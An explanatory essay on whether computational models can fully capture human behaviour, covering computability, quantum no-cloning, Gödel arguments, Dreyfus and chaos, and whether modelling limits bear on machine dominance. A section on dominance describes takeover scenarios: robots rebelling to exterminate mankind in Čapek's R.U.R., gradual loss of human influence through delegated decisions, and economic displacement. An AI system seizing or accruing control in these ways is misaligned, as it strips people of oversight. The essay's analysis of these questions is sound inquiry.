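# Whether human behaviour can be fully modelled by computers, and what human adaptability implies for machine dominance

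## What it would mean to model a person completely

Computational models of human behaviour are programs that take in facts about people and their circumstances and predict what those people do or would do. Economists use them to forecast spending, and transport planners use them to forecast traffic. More recently, researchers have had large language models answer questionnaires as particular people would. These programs learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage plausibly. All these models leave a great deal out. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a model could ever leave nothing out, and some think we could tell from the answer whether machines could come to dominate people.

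The argument that joins the two questions runs as follows:

1. No computational model can capture a person completely.
2. Machines can dominate only what they can completely model.
3. Therefore machines cannot dominate people.

The argument is logically valid, so anyone who accepts its two premises must accept the conclusion. But the premises have little to do with each other. The limits of modelling are a matter for mathematics, neuroscience, and experiments that compare a model's predictions with what people do. What it takes to dominate somebody is a question about power, which no theorem about the brain will answer. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, agrees that computers will never match the general intelligence of people, but thinks they may still rule the world. If somebody built a perfect model of a person, the argument would fail, but it would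 not follow that machines were going to dominate anyone.

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022), by an AI entrepreneur and a philosopher, defends an argument similar to the three-step one: the brain is too complex to model, so nobody can build a machine as intelligent as people, so machines will not take over. But it concerns a model that engineers would need to build the machine, not one that the machine would need of the people it rules. "Cannot be modelled" is also ambiguous. It may mean that no such model could exist, or that one could exist but nobody will ever obtain it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) defends only the second claim.

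A separate argument reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any limit on modelling. The argument is that people have coped with upheavals before and will adapt to capable machines as well, either by their own efforts or by combining with the machines. People could adapt this way even if they were perfectly predictable, since a predictable creature may still learn fast, and they could fail to adapt even if nobody can model them. Testing the argument requires evidence about how quickly people adjust, how quickly machines improve, and whether people and machines together do better than machines alone.

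### Describing, explaining, predicting, simulating, emulating

"Modelling" covers at least five activities. Suppose that a woman called Marta travels to work either by bicycle or by bus.

A *description* of her habits records what she did. Over 200 working days she cycled on 140 and took the bus on 60, and most of the bus days were wet.

An *explanation* gives the reason. Marta meets clients first thing in the morning and does not want to arrive soaked. It also supports claims about what would happen if things were different. For example, she would cycle in the rain if she had a job without clients.

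A *prediction* concerns a case whose outcome is not yet known. For example, rain is forecast for tomorrow, so Marta will take the bus. Landgrebe and Smith rank describing, explaining and predicting in rising order of usefulness to science, and hold that prediction needs a causal model. That requirement seems too strong for everyday purposes. If Marta's neighbour also hates rain, his bicycle standing in the hall at half past eight is a decent sign that she is on the bus, even though it doesn't explain her choice.

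A *simulation* produces a whole course of behaviour. Given a year of weather and appointments, a simulation of Marta returns a year of bicycle days and bus days that looks like hers. An *emulation* does this too, but by copying the mechanism, so an emulation of Marta would take the bus for her reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce brains in computers, defines a simulation as matching a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the internal causes, and an emulation as matching them by running the same internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail.

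As long as life goes on as before, nobody could use the travel record to tell the two apart. The difference shows when a flood closes the only bridge. The simulation's data contain nothing like this, so the situation is *out-of-distribution*, or unlike the cases the model learned from. The program may go on choosing between bicycle and bus when the real Marta has rung the office and gone back to bed. Zanichelli and colleagues make the same point with a language model that has learned from one person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent one. A true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

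Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, use "emulation" more loosely than the brain survey does, and count a weather forecast as a partial emulation of the weather. Their claim that machines cannot emulate people therefore covers more than copying a brain.

### Complete models and merely good ones

A *complete model* of a person is a computational model that reproduces everything the person would do, in any situation, as accurately as anything could. Because the definition concerns only behaviour, a simulation that never went wrong would qualify without being an emulation, however it worked internally. An emulation does not automatically qualify, since Zanichelli and colleagues stress that a program may meet their minimum standard for an emulation and still be inaccurate.

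"In any situation" is the most demanding phrase in the definition. It includes situations that never occur, and an experimenter can test only a few of all those possible. Tests can therefore show that a model is incomplete, but no number of successes can prove that one is complete. "As accurately as anything could" makes the standard easier to meet. If some of what Marta does is due to chance, a complete model only has to give the correct probabilities for it.

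People often present weaker achievements as complete models of a person. One is a model that is accurate on average over a population. For example, a bus company may know that when it rains, thirty of every hundred cyclists will take the bus, but not which thirty. It does not need to know, because its errors about individuals cancel out.

A model may also be accurate *as a probability*, which means that Marta cycles on about 70 per cent of the days to which it gives a 70 per cent chance of cycling. This kind of accuracy is easy to achieve. She cycled on 140 days out of 200, so a program that gives a 70 per cent chance every morning will be right in this sense over the year, even if it takes no account of the weather.

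A model may instead be accurate enough for a purpose. A company that wants to run enough buses, for example, can tolerate being wrong by a few passengers. Landgrebe and Smith include purposes in their standard, the "adequate and synoptic" model. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) summarises their definitions. A model is adequate if it meets a stated set of requirements and any remaining error is either too small to measure or irrelevant to those requirements. It is synoptic if it could also be used to engineer the system or emulate its behaviour. Such a model may fall well short of a complete one, depending on who sets the requirements.

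### A typical person and this person

Simon also distinguishes between modelling a type and modelling a token, and he explains the difference with hurricanes. Meteorologists can model the type by building a model hurricane that forms, drifts and weakens much as real ones do. But except in a few special cases, they cannot say more than a few hours ahead exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit. That would require a model of the token, the individual storm.

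A *type-level model* of a person behaves as people in general do, while a *token-level model* does what one particular person will do. A population average gives only a figure, such as thirty in a hundred. A type-level model goes further and produces an invented individual, such as a commuter who owns a bicycle and has habits and excuses, whom nobody could pick out as artificial from a list of real people. It still may not predict how a particular commuter, Marta, will travel on Thursday.

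Simon grants, for the sake of argument, that no model of one particular person will ever be fully reliable, at least when that person faces a hard choice with little to guide them. Small differences in the brain could decide such a choice, which would then affect later ones. He points out that the same limit applies to machines. Anyone who tried to copy an artificial neural network without knowing its exact parameters would have the same problem, because one slightly stronger connection could change the network's later decisions.

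The first premise of the three-step argument is easiest to defend if "completely" means a token-level model that holds in every situation. But the word must mean the same thing in the second premise, which then looks much less plausible, since it would mean that machines cannot dominate Marta unless they can predict her every move. If "completely" means "well enough for the purpose", the second premise becomes more plausible and the first less so. A defender of the argument needs a single reading that makes both premises true, and whether one exists depends on what dominance requires.

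### The noise ceiling

People are not consistent, and any test of a model against a person has to account for this. Suppose Marta fills in a yes-or-no questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, and gives the same answer to 80 per cent of the questions. A model built from data about her predicts 68 per cent of her answers correctly. It would be unfair to mark the model down for all 32 missing points when Marta herself misses 20. Researchers therefore divide 68 by 80 to get 0.85, which means the model matches Marta's answers 85 per cent as well as she does herself.

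The *noise ceiling* is the best score any predictor could reach given this inconsistency. Marta's repeat rate is a convenient but low estimate of it. If she leans towards one answer on each question but sometimes gives the other, a predictor that knew all her leanings and always guessed the more likely answer would beat her repeat rate. With a repeat rate of 80 per cent, it could score up to about 89 per cent if she leaned equally strongly on every question. A score of 1.0 on the divided scale is therefore slightly below the best possible score.

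A second problem with this scale is that a model can score 0.63 by guessing at random, because tossing a coin would get half of Marta's answers right. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) presents a stricter measure, which economists call completeness. It is the share of the gap between a naive guess and the best achievable prediction that a model closes. If we take 80 per cent as the best achievable, the gap is 30 points, and the model that scored 0.85 has closed 18 of them, giving a completeness of 0.6.

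Economists' measure of "completeness" applies to one task and one set of facts, so a theory can score highly and still be far from a complete model of a person. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) rates a well-known theory of how people value gambles at 95 per cent, which means that hardly any better prediction is possible from the same facts about the gambles. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) divides a theory's error into the part that a better theory could remove and the noise that comes from looking at only some of the relevant facts. If we know only the weather, Marta's choice of the bus on a dry Tuesday is noise, but it may be predictable if we also know that she slept for three hours. The best possible accuracy rises as relevant facts are added, and a complete model would have to reach the accuracy possible with all of them.

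### Adapting, combining and dominating

*Adaptability* is the ability to cope with situations that neither evolution nor training has prepared one for. The flooded bridge is a mild example. Landgrebe and Smith adopt the psychologist William Stern's definition of basic intelligence, "the ability to adapt to new situations", and hold that all animals have this ability.

A *hybrid* is any arrangement in which people and machines produce a result together, from a clerk with a spreadsheet to a patient with a brain implant. *The future of human-AI collaboration* (2021) adds the hope that the people and machines will improve each other over time.

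A *superintelligence* is an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three ways a system could be superintelligent: it might think like a person but faster, work like a large group of people, or do things that no person can do.

*Machine dominance*, finally, is a state in which machines, not people, determine what happens in matters people care about. Writers use "dominance" in four senses, one of which, *better performance at tasks*, does not fit this definition. In 2020, *Human ≠ AGI* made the bold claim that AI already "dominates humans in most domains of human interest", but that claim is about scores. A chess program can beat every human player without having any power over people.

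A *sudden seizure of power* is the version familiar from fiction. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which Fjelland retells, a few unusually intelligent robots organise a rebellion and decide to exterminate mankind. Smith had this kind of story in mind when he told Digital Trends that a machine without a will cannot have an evil will, and that without an evil will there is nothing to fear.

His reply does not address the *gradual loss of human influence*, which does not require the machine to have a will. People hand over one decision after another because the machine handles each better, until they can no longer check the results or take the decisions back. *Cognitive Architecture for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Intelligence* (2022) expects human-machine hybrids to outperform both people and machines working separately, but warns of the same danger in them, since the machine's role may grow until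 it directs the partnership.

In *economic displacement*, machines do the work employers used to pay people to do. Those people lose their income and with it much of their bargaining power, without any machine giving orders. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that wholesale replacement becomes possible once a single system combines high autonomy, broad scope and high competence, as people do. Displacement may also lead to something worse. In Čapek's play, the robots take over the work and the factory sells them all over the world before any of them rebels.

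## Whether human behaviour is computable in principle

The strongest form of the claim that no computational model can capture a person completely is that no computer could do it even in principle, however large and fast it was and however much data it had about the person. To judge that claim, we need to know what computers could do with no limits on their size or speed. The standard account dates from 1936, before electronic computers existed.

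### What the Church-Turing thesis covers

In that year the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed exact definitions of calculating by rote. Logicians call a procedure an *effective method* if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, and can be carried out by a person with pencil and paper who only follows the instructions. Long division is an example. Turing's definition used an imaginary device, the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed list of instructions. The *Church-Turing thesis* is the claim that Turing machines can carry out every effective method. A *universal* Turing machine can do the work of any other Turing machine if that machine's instructions are written on its tape. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with limited memory.

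Turing machines cannot compute everything. For example, no Turing machine can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. There are also numbers whose digits no program can print, because all possible programs can be listed one by one and there are too many infinite decimals to list that way. So it makes sense to ask whether human behaviour is uncomputable too.

The Church-Turing thesis does not settle whether human behaviour is computable, although people often cite it as if it did. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1992 that the thesis trivially implies that a digital computer can simulate the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) objects that Church and Turing were writing about people who calculate by rote, which was the job of a "computer" in 1936. Much human behaviour, such as falling in love, does not involve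 working through written instructions, so the thesis does not cover it.

An argument that brains are computable needs a claim about physics. The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each published such a claim in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version it calls the *Deutsch-Wolfram thesis*: a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. Nobody has proved this, and it could be false.

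### The argument from physics

With the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis as a premise, the case for computability is short:

1. What a person does is the outcome of physical processes in the body and its surroundings.
2. A computer can simulate any finite physical system to any specified accuracy.
3. Therefore a computer can simulate what a person does, to any specified accuracy.

Someone who believes that a soul moves the body will reject the first step, that human behaviour has only physical causes. They must then explain where in the body physical causes stop being sufficient, and physiologists have not found such a place. Most of the serious disagreement is about whether computers can simulate any physical system.

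One reason to doubt that human behaviour is computable is that nature seems to be continuous and computers are not. The voltage across the wall of a nerve cell can take any value within a range, and most of those values have infinitely many digits, which no computer can store. Turing (1950) discussed this problem in the paper that introduced his imitation game, in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He conceded that a small error in the size of an impulse reaching a nerve cell may make a large difference to the impulse leaving it. But he compared the nervous system with a differential analyser, a calculating machine that is also continuous. If somebody asks the analyser for π, its answer will be slightly off, and a digital computer cannot predict exactly how. The computer can still choose at random among 3.12,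 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and the interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

This works because the analyser's own last digits are unreliable. Nerve cells are imprecise too, because heat jostles their molecules and the channels that let charged particles through open and close partly at random. If this noise shifts a cell's voltage by a tenth of a millivolt, the brain cannot reliably use differences of a millionth of a millivolt. A programmer can therefore round the voltage off well below the noise level, add random disturbances of the right size, and get a simulated cell that fires as often and as irregularly as the real one. The simulated cell will not fire at exactly the same moments as the real one, but the real cell would not repeat its own timing either if we could start it twice from states as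 similar as heat allows.

Infinite precision would matter only if some process shielded the later digits from noise and put them to use. Mathematicians have described physical systems that a computer could not simulate. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the equation for waves in three dimensions can lead from a computable starting state to behaviour that no Turing machine can approximate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is still an open question whether such a starting state is physically possible. A second example is an imaginary machine that uses the slowing of time by gravity to determine whether any given program ever stops. These examples show that the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis could fail somewhere in the universe, but neither has a known counterpart in the brain, so they give us little reason to think that it fails there.

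A computer may also be able to simulate a system even if no computer can answer every question about it. For example, a computer can run any program step by step, but there is no general method for finding out whether a program will run forever. This is less of a problem with people because their lives are finite. A simulation of Marta, our commuter, that covered the rest of her life would show whether she ever cycles to work again.

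Quantum physics raises a different difficulty, since it gives only probabilities for some events, such as the decay of a radioactive atom. If such an event makes one of Marta's nerve cells fire and tips her towards taking the bus, no computer could have predicted her choice with certainty. But it could have calculated a 30 per cent chance that she would take the bus and then drawn a random number, which is all we ask of a complete model. Philosophers disagree about whether true randomness would refute the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis, because a Turing machine by itself produces nothing random. This makes little practical difference, since an engineer could connect the computer to a Geiger counter to supply random numbers. The computer scientist Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, imagines a robot that gets its random numbers from decaying atoms. If somebody replaced the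 atoms with a program that imitates them, he argues, it would be odd to say that the robot had suddenly lost its free will.

Another argument for the same conclusion needs hardly any physics. Marta's life is finite, and her senses can distinguish only finitely many situations. A finite table could therefore list every possible history of what she might see, hear and feel up to a given moment, and give for each one the probability, to ten decimal places, of everything she might do next. A program can contain any finite table, so her behaviour is computable. The table would not fit into the universe, and nobody would know how to fill it in. But computability in the mathematical sense is a very weak requirement, and even a creature that nobody could ever predict might meet it.

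### Facts about a person that nobody could copy

The table depends on there being correct probabilities to put in it. Aaronson explores the possibility that, for some human choices, no observer could discover such probabilities, even with unlimited technology. He says he remains sceptical of the idea and offers it as a picture that future findings could refute.

Economists call uncertainty *Knightian* when people cannot reliably put a probability on something. A forecaster might put the chance of a homeowner defaulting on a mortgage between 0.1 and 0.3 and refuse to be more precise. Normally the forecaster could narrow the range by learning more. To make the uncertainty permanent, Aaronson needs facts that the laws of physics prevent anyone from collecting. He relies on the *no-cloning theorem*, under which no machine can copy an unknown quantum state.

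The proof starts with a qubit, the smallest quantum system. Its state has the form α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β determine the chances of measuring 0 or 1. Suppose a machine could copy |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum processes are linear, which means that a combination of two inputs produces the same combination of their outputs. The machine would therefore turn α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩. But two proper copies would be (α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩), which when multiplied out also contains αβ|0⟩|1⟩ and αβ|1⟩|0⟩. The machine's output lacks these terms, so the copy is wrong unless α or β is zero. Measuring the qubit first does not help, because the measurement yields a single 0 or 1 and destroys the remaining information.

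A state like this could affect a choice if the brain magnified it. Aaronson describes a photon that disturbs an electron, which shifts a few molecules near a channel in one nerve cell. The channel opens, the cell fires, other cells fire, and the person decides differently. He thinks one nerve cell close to its firing point might change the odds of a decision considerably. He contrasts this with the weather, where adding one butterfly would hardly change a 23 per cent chance of a storm in Shanghai next year, because the forecast already averages over millions of other disturbances.

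This would defeat every observer only if several conditions held. If the photon came from a laser, an observer could calculate the probabilities by measuring the laser, without touching the brain. The uncertainty remains only if the quantum state dates from the beginning of the universe and has never depended on anything large enough to measure harmlessly. Aaronson considers whether the faint radiation left over from the early universe could carry such states, but that radiation set out some 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and it would be strange if people lost their freedom in a deep mine because the radiation could not reach them. The brain must also magnify the state quickly enough to affect the decision, without leaving other traces from which an observer could reconstruct the state.

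One objection that Aaronson takes particularly seriously concerns a hypothetical AI program that converses as well as a person and settles close decisions by consulting the movements of a gerbil in a box. If the gerbil is unpredictable in the Knightian sense, then so is the program, but it would be absurd to think that the gerbil had made the program free. According to the objection, the same should hold when the source of unpredictability is inside the skull. Aaronson replies that we could disconnect the gerbil and leave the program unchanged, whereas in the brain the source of the noise may be inseparable from the thinking. He admits that it may equally turn out to be separable, and neuroscientists will have to find out which is true. If everything that matters to thought happens on a scale far larger than that of quantum states, a scanner could record all of it without disturbing anything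 important.

Even if all of Aaronson's conditions held, they would rule out only a perfect token-level copy of a person. Type-level models and quite good token-level ones would still be possible, since he sees no obstacle to a digital "mockup" that fools close friends and relatives, possibly for decades. But the best possible model of Marta might only narrow her chance of accepting a job abroad to somewhere between 40 and 80 per cent. That model would technically meet our definition of a complete model, since nothing could do better, but few people would feel that it had captured her.

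### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Aaronson accepts that a computer could apply the laws of physics and doubts only that anybody could learn enough about the starting conditions. The physicist Roger Penrose goes further, arguing in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that some of the laws at work in the brain must be uncomputable. His reason comes from logic, and the philosopher Lucas (1961) had already used it in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* to argue that minds are not machines.

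The argument depends on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A *formal system* is a set of starting assumptions and exact rules for deriving further statements from them, so that a machine could check every proof. It is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed how to construct, in any formal system that can handle simple arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "G cannot be proved in this system". If the system could prove G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists. It would then have proved that G is false, contradicting itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since this is what G means, G is true.

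Lucas argues from this as follows:

1. A machine has finitely many kinds of operation and finitely many built-in assumptions, so whatever truths of arithmetic it produces correspond to the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So the machine is not a complete model of that person's mind.
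5. The same reasoning applies to any machine whatever, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

Lucas argues that adding the missing sentence to the machine's assumptions does not get around the problem, because it makes a different machine with a Gödel sentence of its own. Even if we programmed the machine to go on adding Gödel sentences for ever, the enlarged system would have a new one. He compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must first present one definite machine, and Lucas then names something it cannot do.

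Turing had already discussed an argument of this kind in 1950. He observed that people often give wrong answers too, and that outwitting one machine in this way does not mean outwitting all machines at once. Lucas reasonably replies that he is trying to show only that minds are different from machines, not that they are better, and that a single difference is enough to show this.

A more damaging objection is that Gödel's proof is conditional. It shows that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To go beyond the machine, a person has to know that the system is consistent. If the machine is meant to model the person's own mind, this means knowing that one's own mathematical thinking contains no contradiction, and Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Feeling certain is not a safe guide either. The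 logician Gottlob Frege was confident of the principles on which he had based arithmetic until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* collects Lucas's replies to the objection that human minds may be inconsistent. He grants that people contradict themselves but says they do so by mistake, not as a policy, since they give up one of the two claims when someone points out the conflict. He also argues that anything follows from a contradiction in ordinary logic, so an inconsistent machine would be ready to believe anything, whereas we don't believe, for example, that we live on Mars. But a contradiction may go unnoticed, as the one in Frege's system did, and then it won't lead anyone to such beliefs. Finally, Lucas suggests that we have to assume our own consistency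 to think at all, which may be true, but the assumption could still be false.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a separate difficulty in 1967. To construct a system's Gödel sentence, one has to understand the system in detail. If the mind is a machine, its program is probably so complicated that no person could write out the corresponding sentence, let alone see that it was true. Gödel's theorem therefore implies only that either no formal system captures our ability to do arithmetic, or one does and we cannot comprehend it. Lucas replies that other mathematicians and computers could help. They could help construct the sentence, but somebody would still have to know that the system was consistent.

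In 1962, C. H. Whiteley applied the argument to Lucas himself with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he is being inconsistent, and if he doesn't, there is a truth that he cannot consistently assert but the rest of us can. This shows that missing a truth of this sort does not prove that someone is a machine, so it does not show that Lucas is one.

A model of a person is also not a machine for proving theorems. A program that simulated Lucas's brain cell by cell would follow its rules without error, but the sentences the simulated Lucas spoke would not be theorems of any system, and some would be mistaken. If shown a formal system and its Gödel sentence, the simulation would say it could see that the sentence was true, just as Lucas would. David Boyer objected in 1983 that a person's output is finite, so a machine could contain all of it. Lucas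 answered that we must consider what a living person could still do, not only what they end up doing. That is a good answer to a recording, but not to the table described earlier, which covers everything that might happen to a person, not only what does.

If the Gödel argument fails, Penrose has lost his main reason for thinking that the brain uses uncomputable physics, and the idea has little independent support. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that tiny tubes in nerve cells, called microtubules, respond to undiscovered effects of quantum gravity. Aaronson objects that delicate quantum states would break down too quickly in the warm, wet brain, that other cells also contain microtubules, and that in centuries of experience we have found only laws that a computer can simulate. In his view, the Gödel argument establishes only that someone who knows a machine's code can expose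 it as a machine. They could do that without any logic, by checking the machine's answers against the code. He thinks the important question is whether anyone outside the machine can know the code.

### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Turing came close to the same point in replying to what he called the argument from informality of behaviour. Suppose that a driver's rule is to stop at a red light and go at a green one. What should the driver do if a fault makes both come on together? It may be safest to stop, but stopping may cause some further difficulty, for which the driver will need another rule. Turing agreed that nobody could write down rules to cover every eventuality. The argument he was considering goes on to conclude that people are not machines:

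1. If people had a definite set of rules by which they regulated their lives, they would be no better than machines.
2. People have no such set of rules.
3. Therefore people are not machines.

This is a fallacy. Even if it's true that if Marta took the bus, she got to work, it doesn't follow that if she didn't take the bus, she stayed at home. Turing suspected that people overlook the mistake because they confuse two kinds of rule. *Rules of conduct* are instructions that a person can be aware of and act on, such as stopping at red lights. *Laws of behaviour* are laws of nature as they apply to the human body, and his example is that if you pinch a man he will squeak. If we read "rules" as laws of behaviour throughout, the argument becomes valid, because anything without such laws would not be a machine. But then we have no reason to believe the second premise, that there are no such laws,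 because however long scientists have searched without success, they can never say that they have searched enough.

Turing showed how little a failed search proves by describing a program he had written for the computer at Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, the program returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to use these outputs to predict the result for a number they had not yet tried. He gave no proof that this was impossible, but modern ciphers rely on the same difficulty, which makes his claim plausible.

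So a thing can be entirely governed by rules that an observer cannot find. Failing to discover the laws behind Marta's choices would not show that there are none, and even a proof that they exist would not let anyone predict what she will do. Turing's program is an extreme case, though, because he wrote it to be baffling, whereas anyone who shares an office with Marta soon learns that she avoids the rain. Anyone who opened the machine and read the program's instructions could also have worked out every reply, but to do the same with Marta we would have to read her brain.

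### Skills that do not consist of rules

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more ambitious case about rules of conduct. At the time, most AI researchers wrote *symbolic* programs, which store facts as sentences or lists and apply explicit rules to them. Dreyfus argued that human skill does not work like this. A learner driver may follow a rule to change gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the car and would drive worse by thinking about it. He also argued that if we needed a further rule to tell us when each rule applies, we would need endless rules, so at some point a person must simply see what the situation calls for.

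Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described an informal test of this. The chess master Julio Kaplan played games at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers read to him at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own. Since he was busy adding, he can hardly have been working out his moves step by step. The test involved only one man and a few games, but research on expertise has since supported the general idea that experts recognise familiar patterns.

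Dreyfus was largely right about symbolic programs. In the 1970s and 1980s engineers interviewed doctors and other specialists, wrote down their rules and used them to build "expert systems". Some worked well within a narrow field, but they could fail badly on cases that any sensible person would find easy, and nobody managed to write down all the common sense they lacked. But a program does not always have to work the way an expert does to match the expert's results. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by examining about two hundred million positions a second, a different method from his.

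The argument has much less force against learned networks. Such a network starts with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes them little by little until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody gives it rules for recognising a face or finishing a sentence, and what it learns is more like the experienced driver's feel for the gears than the learner's rule. Yet the computer only multiplies, adds and compares numbers according to exact instructions. A system wholly governed by rules can therefore have a skill without having rules of conduct for it, so the lack of such rules in people does not show that a computer could not reproduce what they do. Dreyfus had never denied that people obey physical laws. He said that planets do not solve equations as they go round the sun, although equations describe their motion.

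Dreyfus later accepted that neural networks escape his objection to explicit rules, but he raised another. Any set of examples has many things in common, and a network may pick up the wrong one. He liked to tell a story, probably a legend, about a network the army had trained to spot tanks in photographs of a forest. The pictures with tanks had been taken in different weather from those without, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. He thought a machine would generalise as people do only if it shared something of their bodies and needs. He may be right, but this is a claim about how engineers would have to build and train the machine, and it gives no reason to think the behaviour is uncomputable.

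### Beliefs, desires and strict laws

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "Mental Events" (1970) that no strict laws connect mental events with physical ones. A strict law holds without exceptions and without the qualification "other things being equal". His view rules out, for example, a strict law that whenever a brain is in a certain state, its owner intends to take the bus.

Davidson argued that no exact law could connect descriptions of beliefs and desires with physical descriptions, because the two must meet different standards. When we attribute beliefs and desires to people, we have to make them more or less reasonable. For example, we say that Marta is taking the bus to stay dry only because we also think she believes it is raining, knows that buses have roofs, and doesn't enjoy getting wet. If we learn that she thought the day was fine, we revise the whole explanation so that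 her behaviour still makes sense. Physicists don't apply this standard when they describe electrons.

Davidson's argument does not show that simulating a person is impossible, because he also held that every mental event is a physical event and that two people could not differ mentally without differing physically. A programmer who simulated Marta's body cell by cell would use only physical laws, none of which involve intentions. The simulated body would walk to the simulated bus stop, and we would explain its walk as we explain Marta's, by fitting beliefs and desires to what it does. Davidson's argument does count against the more familiar ambition of listing everything Marta believes and wants and deducing exactly what she will do. On his view, people who work with beliefs and preferences, as most economists and psychologists do, should expect their generalisations to have exceptions however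 much data they collect.

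## Whether the brain is too complex to model

Even if a computer could in principle reproduce everything a person does, somebody would have to find the right program, and Landgrebe and Smith think nobody ever will. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but point out that an exact description of one brain would have to specify the state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, along with everything around the brain that exchanges energy and information with it.

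### The argument from complexity

They direct the argument against *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI. By this they mean an AI that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. In the first edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith reason as follows:

- A1. An AGI would need an intelligence at least comparable to ours.
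- A2. Engineers can produce such an intelligence only by emulating the human brain and nervous system in software.
- B1. To emulate a system, they need a mathematical model that predicts how it will behave.
- B2. Nobody can build a model of this kind for a complex system.
- B3. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
- B4. So nobody can emulate them.
- C. So an AGI is impossible.

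A complex system in their sense is more than a complicated one. A car has thousands of parts, but engineers can predict what it will do, so Landgrebe and Smith call it a *logic system*. Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, also counts the Chernobyl power station as non-complex in normal operation, but as complex from the moment its power surged in 1986. His other examples of complex systems include every organism, every family and the New York Stock Exchange. The book lists seven marks of complexity:

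1. The system *changes and evolves*, and gains new kinds of parts. A family gains a baby and later, perhaps, a stepfather.
2. Its *interactions depend on the elements*. Mass, position and velocity are enough to work out a planet's orbit, but each kind of molecule in a cell reacts in its own way.
3. It shows *force overlay*, which means that several of the basic forces of physics matter at once. When Marta, our commuter, stands up, gravity pulls her blood downwards while electromagnetic forces make her heart muscle contract.
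4. It is *non-ergodic*, so what happens to one case over time may differ from the average over many cases. A gambler can go broke at a game in which the average winnings rise.
5. It is *driven*, because energy from outside keeps it from settling down. Marta's body stays warm and active as long as she eats.
6. It is *context-dependent*, because its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. A sandwich belongs to Marta's surroundings at noon and is part of Marta by the evening.
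7. It is *chaotic*, which means that small differences at the start grow into large ones, as they do in the weather.

Landgrebe and Smith hold that any one of these marks makes a system complex, and that people have all seven. But if one mark is enough, B2 looks false. The solar system is on Smith's list of non-complex systems, but the planets move chaotically. A tiny error in the Earth's position today would grow over tens of millions of years until nobody could predict where on its orbit the Earth will be. Astronomers can still predict eclipses centuries ahead. Whether we can model the solar system therefore depends on how far ahead and how accurately we need to predict.

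In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon therefore takes the argument to be about systems with all seven marks. This reading is more charitable, but it leaves open how the marks together prevent modelling. Of the seven marks, chaos and non-ergodicity have the clearest mathematics, so we can work out what each rules out.

### What chaos rules out

One mathematical rule replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1−x). Applied repeatedly from 0.3, it gives 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943, 0.0225 and 0.0879. The rule involves no randomness, so anyone who starts from 0.3 will get the same numbers.

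Suppose we know the starting value only to within one part in ten billion. The error doubles with each step on average, so it grows about a thousandfold every ten steps. After thirty steps it has grown about a billionfold, and the forecast is wrong by about 0.1. A few steps later, the forecast is no better than a guess. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about ten steps.

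But we do know how often the numbers fall in each part of the range. For almost every starting value, the long-run share of numbers below x is (2/π) arcsin √x. About 20 per cent are below 0.1, another 20 per cent are above 0.9, and only about 13 per cent lie between 0.4 and 0.6. We can also imitate the sequence by starting the rule from a different number. The imitation will have the same frequencies and the same patterns, such as always taking several steps to climb back after a number very close to 0, so nobody who saw the two sequences side by side could tell which was the original.

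Chaos therefore rules out a token-level model beyond a certain number of steps, but not type-level simulation. It does not even rule out a complete model, because a complete model only has to be as accurate as any model could be.

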